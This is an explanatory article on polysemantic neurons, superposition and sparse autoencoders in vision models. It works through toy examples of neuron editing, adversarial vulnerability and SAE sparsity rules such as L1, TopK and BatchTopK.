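# Sparse autoencoder features in place of polysemantic neurons in vision models

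## Neurons, features and polysemanticity in image models

A single neuron in an image model often responds to several unrelated things, so its value on a given picture is ambiguous, and switching it off changes more than researchers intend. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, on the model's internal activity to get units that are better to inspect and edit. The SAE expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called an SAE feature, stands for one thing, and they select, remove or amplify these features instead of neurons.

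Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal parts. The method assumes that the model contains cleaner units than neurons and that a preference for sparsity will find them. This assumption is contested. Reconstructing a layer's activity from a few SAE features shows that the activity can be described this way, but it doesn't show that the vision model itself uses those features.

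### Activation vectors and tokens

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers. A neuron is one entry in that list, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector, $h = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as any weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one entry.

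InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied neuron by neuron, is a convolutional network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of nearby outputs from the previous layer, then applies a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The weights form a small filter that the network applies at every position, so a layer's output is a grid with an activation vector at each point. Each vector has one coordinate per filter.

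A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 14×14-pixel patches gives 256 patch tokens. Many vision transformers add another vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step (also called an MLP) transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that all layers read from and write to. That description is about text models, but vision transformers have the same design.

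Three image encoders recur in the SAE literature, mostly as vision transformers. CLIP (OpenAI, 2021) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. SigLIP (Google, 2023) trains on the same kind of pairs but scores each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. DINOv2 (Meta, 2023) uses no captions and learns to produce consistent outputs for different crops and partly masked versions of the same picture.

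### Neurons with several meanings

The best-known polysemantic neuron in vision is the InceptionV1 unit labelled 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to check whether these share a hidden property, such as two round shapes side by side. The method starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step until the neuron responds strongly. The resulting pictures contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no subtle element common to them all.

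A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic when it responds to one. A neuron that responds to varied inputs is not necessarily polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which are two cases of one concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction and traces the general idea to connectionist work as early as Geoffrey Hinton's in 1981. Neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity".

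Polysemantic neurons also appear in LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model that feeds patch tokens from a CLIP encoder into a language model. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the 7-billion-parameter version. They recorded 352,256 feed-forward neurons and kept the 50 samples that activated each one most. One neuron responded strongly to both donuts and carrots, in the image patches and in the accompanying words. Another responded to people in some images and to a bracket in others, while a third responded only to lamps. All of these neurons appear to be in the language model, downstream of CLIP, so the results show polysemanticity in how visual input is handled but provide little evidence about the image encoder.

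The number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on how the observer groups concepts. Donuts and carrots could both count as food, and Xu and colleagues concede the general point with a neuron for airplanes and airports, which could be read as two concepts or as aviation. The cat-and-car neuron is much harder to reduce to one concept. Judging a neuron monosemantic from its strongest 50 samples out of 23,000 also leaves its weaker responses unexamined, so the lamp neuron is monosemantic at the top of its range but perhaps not below it. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1's curve detectors in seven different ways and still do not exclude a rare second stimulus.

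### Superposition

Olah's group found a clue to the origin of polysemantic neurons in how InceptionV1 detects cars. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no equally pure car detector and spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same image, and the network uses one fewer neuron. The group named this arrangement superposition.

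Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the observation into a general hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly orthogonal directions. There is no settled definition of a feature. They considered defining it as any function of the input or any property that a human understands, but preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For a trained vision model, the relevant notion is the *model feature*, a direction that the model itself uses. Part of the hypothesis is that such directions exist.

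Suppose there are $d$ features with strengths $f_1, \dots, f_d$, and that each has a direction $w_i$ of length one in a layer of $n$ neurons, with $d > n$. The activation vector is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

Reading feature $j$ means projecting $h$ onto $w_j$, which gives

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The last sum is interference, the unwanted response of one feature's readout to the other features. It would vanish if all directions were orthogonal. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$. Interference is also small when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because most terms of the sum are then zero.

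Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and rebuild them with a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature active at strength 1 produces a value of 1 on its own direction, about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the neighbours' values and leaves the active feature at 0.69.

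*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the nonlinearity is essential with the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance. More generally, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. This is the theoretical case for using sparsity to separate a layer into features, and it holds for networks whose features the experimenter built in. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their own toy results carry over to real networks.

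### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can have the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, yet each feature affects both neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether the features can be read back, without reference to neurons.

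The distinction matters more for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which encourages features to align with coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and find it in convolutional neurons and transformer MLPs. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating all its vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would leave the model's behavior unchanged but give it different "neurons". Single coordinates of a patch token or class token would then look polysemantic even if the model had enough dimensions to represent each feature separately.

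Chance can also put two features on one neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, presents theory and experiments for this second origin of polysemanticity. Training begins from random weights, so some neuron will correlate with a given feature slightly better than the others do, and training then strengthens that lead. If the same neuron also leads for a second, unrelated feature, it may end up carrying both. With $d$ features and $n$ neurons, any two features start with the same leading neuron with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of such pairs is $d(d-1)/2n$. That is about eight pairs for 256 features in a layer of 4,096 neurons, even though the layer has sixteen neurons for every feature. Training may still separate features that start on the same neuron, and the account is most plausible for features that seldom occur together,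 since training then puts little pressure on them to separate.

Lecomte and colleagues attribute the effect to several sources, including regularization (a training penalty on large values) and noise in the neurons. They present it as a cause of polysemanticity in addition to the shortage of neurons, not instead of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves, adds that noise such as dropout (the random silencing of neurons during training) may encourage redundant copies of features, which then share neurons. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the polysemantic neurons in a large vision model.

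A single layer can contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as happens in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) offers one explanation, which is that a layer has limited capacity to divide among features, and the best division can give some features their own dimension while others share. The evidence from trained image models consists of individual cases. InceptionV1 has clean curve detectors in an early layer and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars in a later one. These examples show that both kinds occur in one model, but not in what proportions they occur in any single layer.

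### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind the search for better units lies the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network's activations are sums of directions, each of which carries one concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, state the version that motivates SAEs on vision models. An activation vector $e$ with $p$ coordinates is approximately

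$$e \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k ,$$

where the $d_k$ are directions of length one and the $z_k$ are their coefficients on this input. Three conditions apply:

1. There are many more directions than neurons: $m \gg p$.
2. The directions are nearly orthogonal: $|d_k \cdot d_l| \le \delta$ for every pair $k \neq l$, with $\delta$ small.
3. Few directions are active at once: at most $K$ of the coefficients are nonzero, with $K \ll m$.

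None of these three conditions requires a direction to be meaningful. Under the hypothesis, each direction also matches a concept a person would recognise, and Chiaburu and colleagues argue that the formal conditions are at most necessary for this, never sufficient. Meaningless directions can easily meet the first two. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a common token width, typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or less in absolute value, so thousands of random directions are both numerous and nearly orthogonal. The third condition is harder to meet because the few active directions must add up to the real activation vector, but a sparse sum can do this accurately even if its terms match nothing a person could name.

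Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. Chiaburu and colleagues cite research on concepts that fill subspaces of several dimensions, interact with one another, or cannot be separated linearly. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 suggest what this could look like in vision. They come in families that together cover the full range of orientations, and a continuous angle is awkward to represent as a list of separate directions.

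### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding, which explains data with a few active items from a long list, is older than deep learning and began with images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field searched for a set of small image patterns that could be combined to rebuild patches of natural photographs, and penalised solutions that used many patterns at once. The resulting patterns were localised, oriented edges that resembled the preferred stimuli of cells in the primary visual cortex. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing later established when a sparse signal can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. In 2023 two groups, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and one by Hoagy Cunningham, applied sparse coding to the activations of language models. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which compute the coefficients in a single pass, whereas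 classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each input. Work on vision models followed from 2024, when Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, among the layers where Olah's group had catalogued curve detectors by hand. Chiaburu and colleagues recount that early work on vision transformers kept the language-model design almost unchanged. Most of that work trained SAEs on one vector per image, such as the class token. Other groups have since trained them on patch tokens, which makes it possible to see where in the image a feature is active.

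## How polysemantic neurons disrupt explanation, editing and robustness

Polysemantic neurons cause at least three problems. A researcher who labels a neuron from the images that activate it may record only part of what it responds to, and there are clear examples of this in image models. Switching the neuron off to remove one concept damages the other concepts that depend on it, though most measurements of these side effects come from language models. A network whose features overlap may also be easier to fool with imperceptible changes to an image. The evidence for this link is good in toy networks but only partial in real ones.

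### Two neurons and three features

A small example shows how the problem arises. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, along the unit-length directions cat $(0.8, 0.6)$, car $(0.8, -0.6)$ and grass $(-1, 0)$. The neurons can take negative values, as the coordinates of a residual stream do.

With strengths $f$ for the three features, projecting the activation vector $h$ onto the cat direction gives the readout

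$$w_{\text{cat}} \cdot h = f_{\text{cat}} + 0.28\, f_{\text{car}} - 0.8\, f_{\text{grass}} .$$

The coefficient 0.28 is the overlap of the cat and car directions, $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times (-0.6)$. A picture containing only a car at strength 1 therefore produces a cat readout of 0.28. Both this 0.28 and the $-0.8$ that grass contributes are interference.

Now suppose somebody wants to remove "cat" and picks neuron 1, which carries the largest part of the cat direction. Setting neuron $k$ to zero subtracts $w_{jk} h_k$ from the readout of feature $j$, where $w_{jk}$ is the feature's weight on that neuron. If feature $j$ is the only one active, $h_k = f_j w_{jk}$, and the readout that remains is

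$$f_j \,(1 - w_{jk}^2).$$

Cat falls from 1 to 0.36. Car also has a weight of 0.8 on neuron 1, so it falls by the same amount, and grass disappears.

| Picture | Activations | Cat readout, before → after | Car readout, before → after | Grass readout, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 → 0.36 | 0.28 → −0.36 | −0.8 → 0 |
| Car | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 → −0.36 | 1 → 0.36 | −0.8 → 0 |
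| Grass | (−1, 0) | −0.8 → 0 | −0.8 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Cat on grass | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 → 0.36 | −0.52 → −0.36 | 0.2 → 0 |

In the last row, where a cat sits on grass, zeroing the "cat neuron" *raises* the cat readout, because the edit also removes the grass signal that was lowering it. So both the size and the direction of the edit's effect depend on what else is in the picture.

Zeroing neuron 2 works no better. It leaves grass unchanged but reduces cat only from 1 to 0.64, and car again falls by the same amount as cat. Projecting out the cat direction instead of zeroing a neuron does less damage to car, leaving it at 0.92 when it appears alone, but still cuts grass to 0.36 because grass overlaps heavily with cat. The only edit that removes cat without changing the other two features is to subtract the cat direction multiplied by the true strength of cat, which a sparse autoencoder is meant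 to estimate.

### Labels that cover part of a neuron

Neuron 1 has the value 0.8 for both a cat and a car. A researcher who collects its strongest pictures from a dataset with many cats and few cars could easily see fifty cats and label the neuron "cat". That label would miss the neuron's response to cars. Grass is even harder to notice because it lowers the neuron's value, so it never appears among the strongest examples. The neuron described above that responds to both donuts and carrots could likewise be labeled "donut" if donuts fill the top of its list.

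Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found polysemantic neurons in CLIP's image encoder when they automatically described its neurons with text. They measured the part of each neuron's effect that reaches the output through later attention heads, because they argue that neither its direct nor its total contribution captures its function. For each neuron, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images. It also lay close to a single direction in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so they could break that direction into a short list of phrases. The lists often mixed unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

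A neuron that has a real effect on 2% of images or fewer will seem to do nothing in a small sample, so anyone who labels neurons by eye may miss its second meaning. Gandelsman and colleagues also used these mixed meanings to fool CLIP. They mass-produced images containing concepts that share neurons with a wrong class, and CLIP misclassified them. Unlike the imperceptible noise of a typical attack, these changes to a picture's content are visible, but they show that a polysemantic neuron can cause errors in the model as well as mislead researchers.

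Checking every neuron by hand is slow. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for ranking which neurons to study more closely, using CLIP's embeddings to measure how much a neuron's typical pictures differ in meaning. However, the score depends on which pictures are similar in CLIP's embeddings, and CLIP has polysemantic neurons too.

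Even when a neuron is monosemantic and correctly labelled, its label may not predict what editing it will do. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies neurons that respond to speckle, the grainy noise of radar images, in an image model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches. The neurons' values tracked the noise, but restoring 36 of these neurons did not improve the reconstruction. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a neuron's selectivity for a class poorly predicts the effect of ablating it.

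### Side effects of an edit

The clearest measurements of collateral damage come from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) used text classification tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For one category at a time, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they fired and set the top 30% or 50% to zero. A clean edit would ruin accuracy on only the chosen category. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, accuracy on the encyclopedia task fell by 99 points for the chosen category and by 91 points for the rest.

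Their alternative relies on the observation that a neuron's values for each category form a bell curve, and that the curves of different categories often have different centres. They zero the neuron only when its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the chosen category's mean:

$$h_k \in [\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma].$$

With range masking, Llama still lost 99 points on the chosen category, but it lost 66 on the others, 25 fewer than with whole-neuron masking and the largest improvement reported. In a version of GPT-2 trained for the task, the loss on the other categories fell from 15 points to under 2. The edited Llama also kept more of its general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 7.0 before any edit, 12.2 after whole-neuron masking and 7.9 after range masking.

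The result is real but less clear-cut than the headline number. A loss of 66 points on categories the edit wasn't meant to affect still ruins the model. BERT, an older language model, lost no accuracy on the other categories with either method, although its confidence in them dropped. On news topics, GPT-2 kept more of its accuracy on the other categories with range masking but lost more confidence in them. Range masking is also designed to change fewer values on the other categories, so any rule that leaves those inputs mostly alone would share some of its advantage. And the experiment masks a third or a half of a layer at once, far more than a single neuron.

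Activation ranges can't separate every concept either. In the two-neuron layer, a range around 0.8 on neuron 1 excludes grass, whose value is $-1$, but includes both cat and car, whose values are 0.8. The method works to the extent that a neuron's meanings fall in different activation ranges. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap for the neurons that fire most strongly for a category, and much more for those that fire weakly.

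In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) counted the groups of SAE features that each neuron connects to strongly in two small language models, GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M. They then masked or amplified neurons and measured how far the next-word predictions moved in relation to the meanings of those features. The output generally moved more when the neuron connected to more features. The exception was a set of "super-neurons" with more than 500 connected features. Masking these had less effect than masking less polysemantic neurons, but amplifying them had a far greater effect.

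This measures only influence, which is one part of collateral damage. A neuron with large weights would connect to many features and move the output a lot, whether or not its meanings are related. Gong and colleagues report more direct evidence of interference in the same paper. When they pushed the model along one SAE feature's direction, words belonging to an unrelated feature became more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap between the two directions.

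Words with two senses offer a cleaner test, because a neuron edit either separates the senses or does not. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares ablating neurons that distinguish a word's senses ("sense-selective" neurons) with ablating the same number that do not. Across 53 words in GPT-2, ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times more specific. It raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with the intended sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For the word "match", ablating non-selective neurons harmed both senses about equally. The absolute effects were small, however, and the difference narrowed in larger models. Sense-selective neurons had 3–5 times the overall causal effect of non-selective ones in models of up to 345 million parameters, but 1.2–2.1 times in models of 12 to 13 billion.

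*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) holds the strength of the intended effect fixed, so that more influential neurons do not skew the comparison. It studies a transformer trained to have units that are either clearly on or clearly off. Among 294 edited units, those that were nearly always at one extreme had a median off-target effect of 0.000045, while those that spent most of their time in between had a median of 0.017, roughly 370 times as large. The comparison is weaker evidence about polysemanticity because a unit can be clearly on or off and still respond to several concepts, and because the units with larger off-target effects were mostly in the earliest layers, where an edit can spread through the rest of the network.

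Few comparable measurements exist for image models. The speckle experiment shows that editing well-chosen neurons can fail to produce the intended effect, but it doesn't measure how much editing a polysemantic vision neuron damages the other concepts it encodes. The arithmetic of the two-neuron layer applies to any network that stores features along overlapping directions, so there is good reason to expect the same side effects in vision models too, though their size is unknown.

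### Small changes to the input

An adversarial example is an input altered just enough that the network classifies it differently, though a person would not. Superposition may explain why such examples exist. Interference between features stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can disturb thousands of features at once and choose the sign of each disturbance so that the interference adds up.

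Suppose the attacker can change each feature's strength by a small amount $\delta_i$, with total size $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ at most $\varepsilon$. The readout of feature $j$ then changes by $\sum_i \delta_i (w_i \cdot w_j)$. The best strategy makes each $\delta_i$ proportional to the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$, and it achieves a change of

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

If all directions are orthogonal, this is $\varepsilon$. For cat in the two-neuron layer, it is $1.31\,\varepsilon$. When $d$ directions are spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, the sum equals $d/n$, the number of features per dimension.

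If 10,000 features share 768 dimensions and an image activates 20 of them at strength 1, the typical interference on any one readout is about 0.16, which a modest threshold would suppress. But an attack one-tenth the size of that input could shift the readout by about 1.6 while changing the target feature itself by only 0.12 and each of the others by about 0.004. This is a worst case, because a real attacker edits pixels and can't set feature strengths freely, and the network's nonlinearities will block some of the disturbance.

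#### Evidence from toy networks

The 2022 toy models behaved much as this calculation suggests. With attacks limited to one-tenth of the average input size, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

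Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased superposition, which again made the networks more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They then trained the networks on attacked inputs, which lowered the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Causation therefore appears to run both ways in toy models. The robust networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

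Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) make a sharper prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They treat each class as a feature with its own direction. To turn class $s$ into class $t$, the best attack moves the activations along $w_t - w_s$, which affects every other class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. In the two-neuron layer, an attack that turns cat into grass must therefore also suppress car, by 1.08 for each unit of movement along that difference. In their toy classifiers, attacks found by a standard search procedure closely matched the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

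They also separated the effect of crowding from that of the number of classes. Accuracy under attack was 98.7% with two classes in two dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. With ten classes in five dimensions, a larger task with less crowding, it was 87.2%.

#### Evidence from trained image classifiers

Researchers can't yet count the model features in a real image network, so they rely on indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of various strengths. At a given sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that activations are easier to reconstruct when there are fewer features to disentangle.

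That tests one causal direction, from robustness to superposition. They acknowledge that they did not test the other in ResNet18, because they had no way to change its superposition directly. The substitute measure is also open to doubt, because better reconstruction could accompany either more superposition or less. Activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, and Stevinson and colleagues found that a lower effective dimension is associated with *more* visible interference in attacks.

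A second observation in ResNet18 fits the theory better. A strong, multi-step attack raised the number of active SAE features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, whereas a weaker one-step attack barely changed it. An attack that works by disturbing many features at once should produce this kind of increase. However, the SAE was trained on ordinary images, so an unfamiliar activation could turn on extra features because the SAE represents it poorly.

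Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in trained image models, though only in the final layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with a narrow layer of two to ten dimensions just before the classification. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps between class directions. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects on the other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The pattern also appeared in networks without a narrow layer when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of effective dimensions in the representation.

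Interference shapes what the attacks look like, but the same experiments give much weaker evidence that it makes them succeed. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 and ordinary accuracy rose from 58% to 89%. As a share of the pictures each network classified correctly without an attack, the two-dimensional network held up slightly better, at about 20% against 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use the nearly constant accuracy under attack to argue that vulnerability isn't merely a loss of capacity, which seems right. But reducing superposition in the last layer did not make these networks robust either. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment left alone, may be what matters.

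Some of the overlap between class directions may reflect a real resemblance between classes rather than interference. The directions for cat and dog lay closer together than those for dissimilar classes, and networks from different random starting points learned similar arrangements. Removing that part of the overlap would then discard useful information. A neuron that mixes cats with cars is different because those classes do not resemble each other.

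#### The price of removing superposition

Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust requires giving up some of the extra capacity that superposition provides. This would explain why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. The tradeoff could be a poor one for a network that sees only ordinary inputs, where interference is small anyway.

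Other explanations of adversarial examples do not involve superposition. One is that tiny changes to many pixels add up because networks behave almost linearly. Another is that networks learn patterns that do predict the class but are brittle, so an attack changes real evidence that people don't see. A third attributes adversarial examples to the shape of the boundaries between classes. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect the mechanism to vary with the attack and the model. A network that relied on brittle patterns could be vulnerable even if every feature had its own dimension.

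## How a sparse autoencoder turns neurons into dictionary features

To remove the cat feature without disturbing the car or grass features, a researcher needs to know how strongly the cat feature is active in the picture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates this by encoding the activation vector as a long list of coefficients, one for each feature in its dictionary and most of them zero, and then rebuilding the vector from them. Researchers train the SAE on activations from an already trained vision model, whose weights stay fixed.

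### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take a layer of $n$ neurons with activation vector $h$, and an SAE with $m$ features. The encoder first gives each feature $k$ a score,

$$a_k = w_k \cdot (h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b_k$ its bias. The shift $b_{\text{pre}}$ centres the activations, and Chiaburu and colleagues give the geometric median of the training data as the usual choice. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ then turns the scores into coefficients, $z = \sigma(a)$, and sets most of them to zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary directions $d_k$ in those proportions:

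$$\hat h = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k d_k .$$

Each SAE feature has an encoder row, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same weights for both because they expected the same direction to detect and define a feature. This also halved memory use. Sharing the weights was harmless on the residual stream of their language models but was sometimes harmful on MLP activations. Many later SAEs learn the two sets of weights separately.

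Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises coefficients that aren't sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The third, which some designs omit, revives features that have stopped firing. None of the terms refers to concepts, labels or what the later layers of the vision model do with $h$. The reason to expect meaningful features is the linear representation hypothesis, but training produces a dictionary even if that hypothesis is false.

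### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The original ReLU SAEs set negative scores to zero and penalise the sum of the coefficients, $R(z) = \|z\|_1$. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but a count changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow. With the sum as the penalty, the decoder directions must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every coefficient, without making the SAE any sparser.

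In the two-neuron layer, cat is $(0.8, 0.6)$, car is $(0.8, -0.6)$ and grass is $(-1, 0)$. Suppose the encoder rows equal these directions, there is no shift, and every bias is $-0.28$, which exactly cancels the interference between cat and car. A cat picture then gets scores of 0.72 for cat, 0 for car and −1.08 for grass, and the ReLU leaves only cat. The bias removes the false car response, but it also lowers the cat response by 28%. The reconstruction, $(0.576, 0.432)$, therefore points in the right direction but is too short. This loss of strength is called shrinkage.

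The bias alone doesn't make shrinkage unavoidable. If the encoder rows were 1.39 times as long and the biases were −0.39, the same picture would give cat 1 and car 0. The L1 penalty is what makes the repair unattractive. For a picture with one feature at strength $f$, the loss is $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and its minimum lies at

$$z = f - \frac{\lambda}{2} .$$

Every active coefficient shrinks by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength, and those below $\lambda/2$ get a coefficient of zero. With $\lambda = 0.56$, the best coefficient for a cat feature at strength 1 is 0.72.

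In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage in SAEs on OpenAI's language models. They froze the decoder and the set of active features for each input, then searched for the positive coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the coefficients rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had been shrinking them. The correction closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty, so the penalty must also have made the dictionary or the choice of active features worse.

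### Features that occur together

A cat on grass, at $(-0.2, 0.6)$, has readouts of 0.20 for both cat and grass and −0.52 for car. Subtracting 0.28 makes all three negative, so no feature activates, even though cat and grass are both present at full strength.

The encoder is only partly responsible for the features staying inactive, because the loss is also lower when they are inactive. Coefficients of 1 for cat and 1 for grass would reconstruct the picture's vector perfectly but add a penalty of 1.12 when $\lambda = 0.56$. Setting every coefficient to zero gives a loss of only 0.40, the squared length of the vector. The vector is short because the cat and grass directions partly cancel.

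With a weaker penalty, a solver for this one picture would find the right answer, since no other non-negative strengths rebuild $(-0.2, 0.6)$ with a smaller sum. A single encoder pass is more limited, because no choice of row and bias gives the right cat strength for every picture that contains one or two of the three features. For example, a cat row of $(0, 1.67)$ with no bias gives the right strength when the cat is alone or on grass, but gives 0 when the cat is next to a car.

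If cats on grass are rare, these failures hardly affect the training loss, and the SAE can learn the three separate directions from pictures that show one thing at a time. If they are common, training favors adding a fourth dictionary direction along $(-0.32, 0.95)$, meaning "cat on grass", because it would lower the loss on that picture from 0.40 to about 0.28. The vision model has no such feature. The direction would result from how often the combination appears in the training pictures and the size of the penalty. Recovering the model's features therefore depends on those features seldom occurring together, which is often not the case in natural photographs.

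### Other rules for choosing the active features

*TopK* drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can then choose L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, and the penalty no longer shrinks the remaining coefficients. With $k = 1$ and no bias, the cat picture activates cat at its full strength of 1. But every input gets the same number of features, so with $k = 2$ the cat picture also activates car at 0.28. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at equal sparsity, but they still considered a fixed count probably suboptimal.

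Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed TopK's fixed count by applying it to a whole batch. For $B$ inputs, the SAE keeps the $B \times k$ largest scores. On GPT-2 Small, this activated one feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. The threshold is the average of the smallest positive score kept in each batch. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK in both language models tested, but the researchers did not check whether its features were easier to interpret. BatchTopK also gives more features to inputs with high scores, which aren't necessarily the inputs with the most content. Suppose a batch has one picture of a cat and one of a cat on grass, with $k = 1$. If the two highest scores are cat at 1 and a false car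 at 0.28, both from the first picture, the second picture gets no features.

*JumpReLU.* Each feature has its own learned threshold $\theta_k$. A score above it passes unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero:

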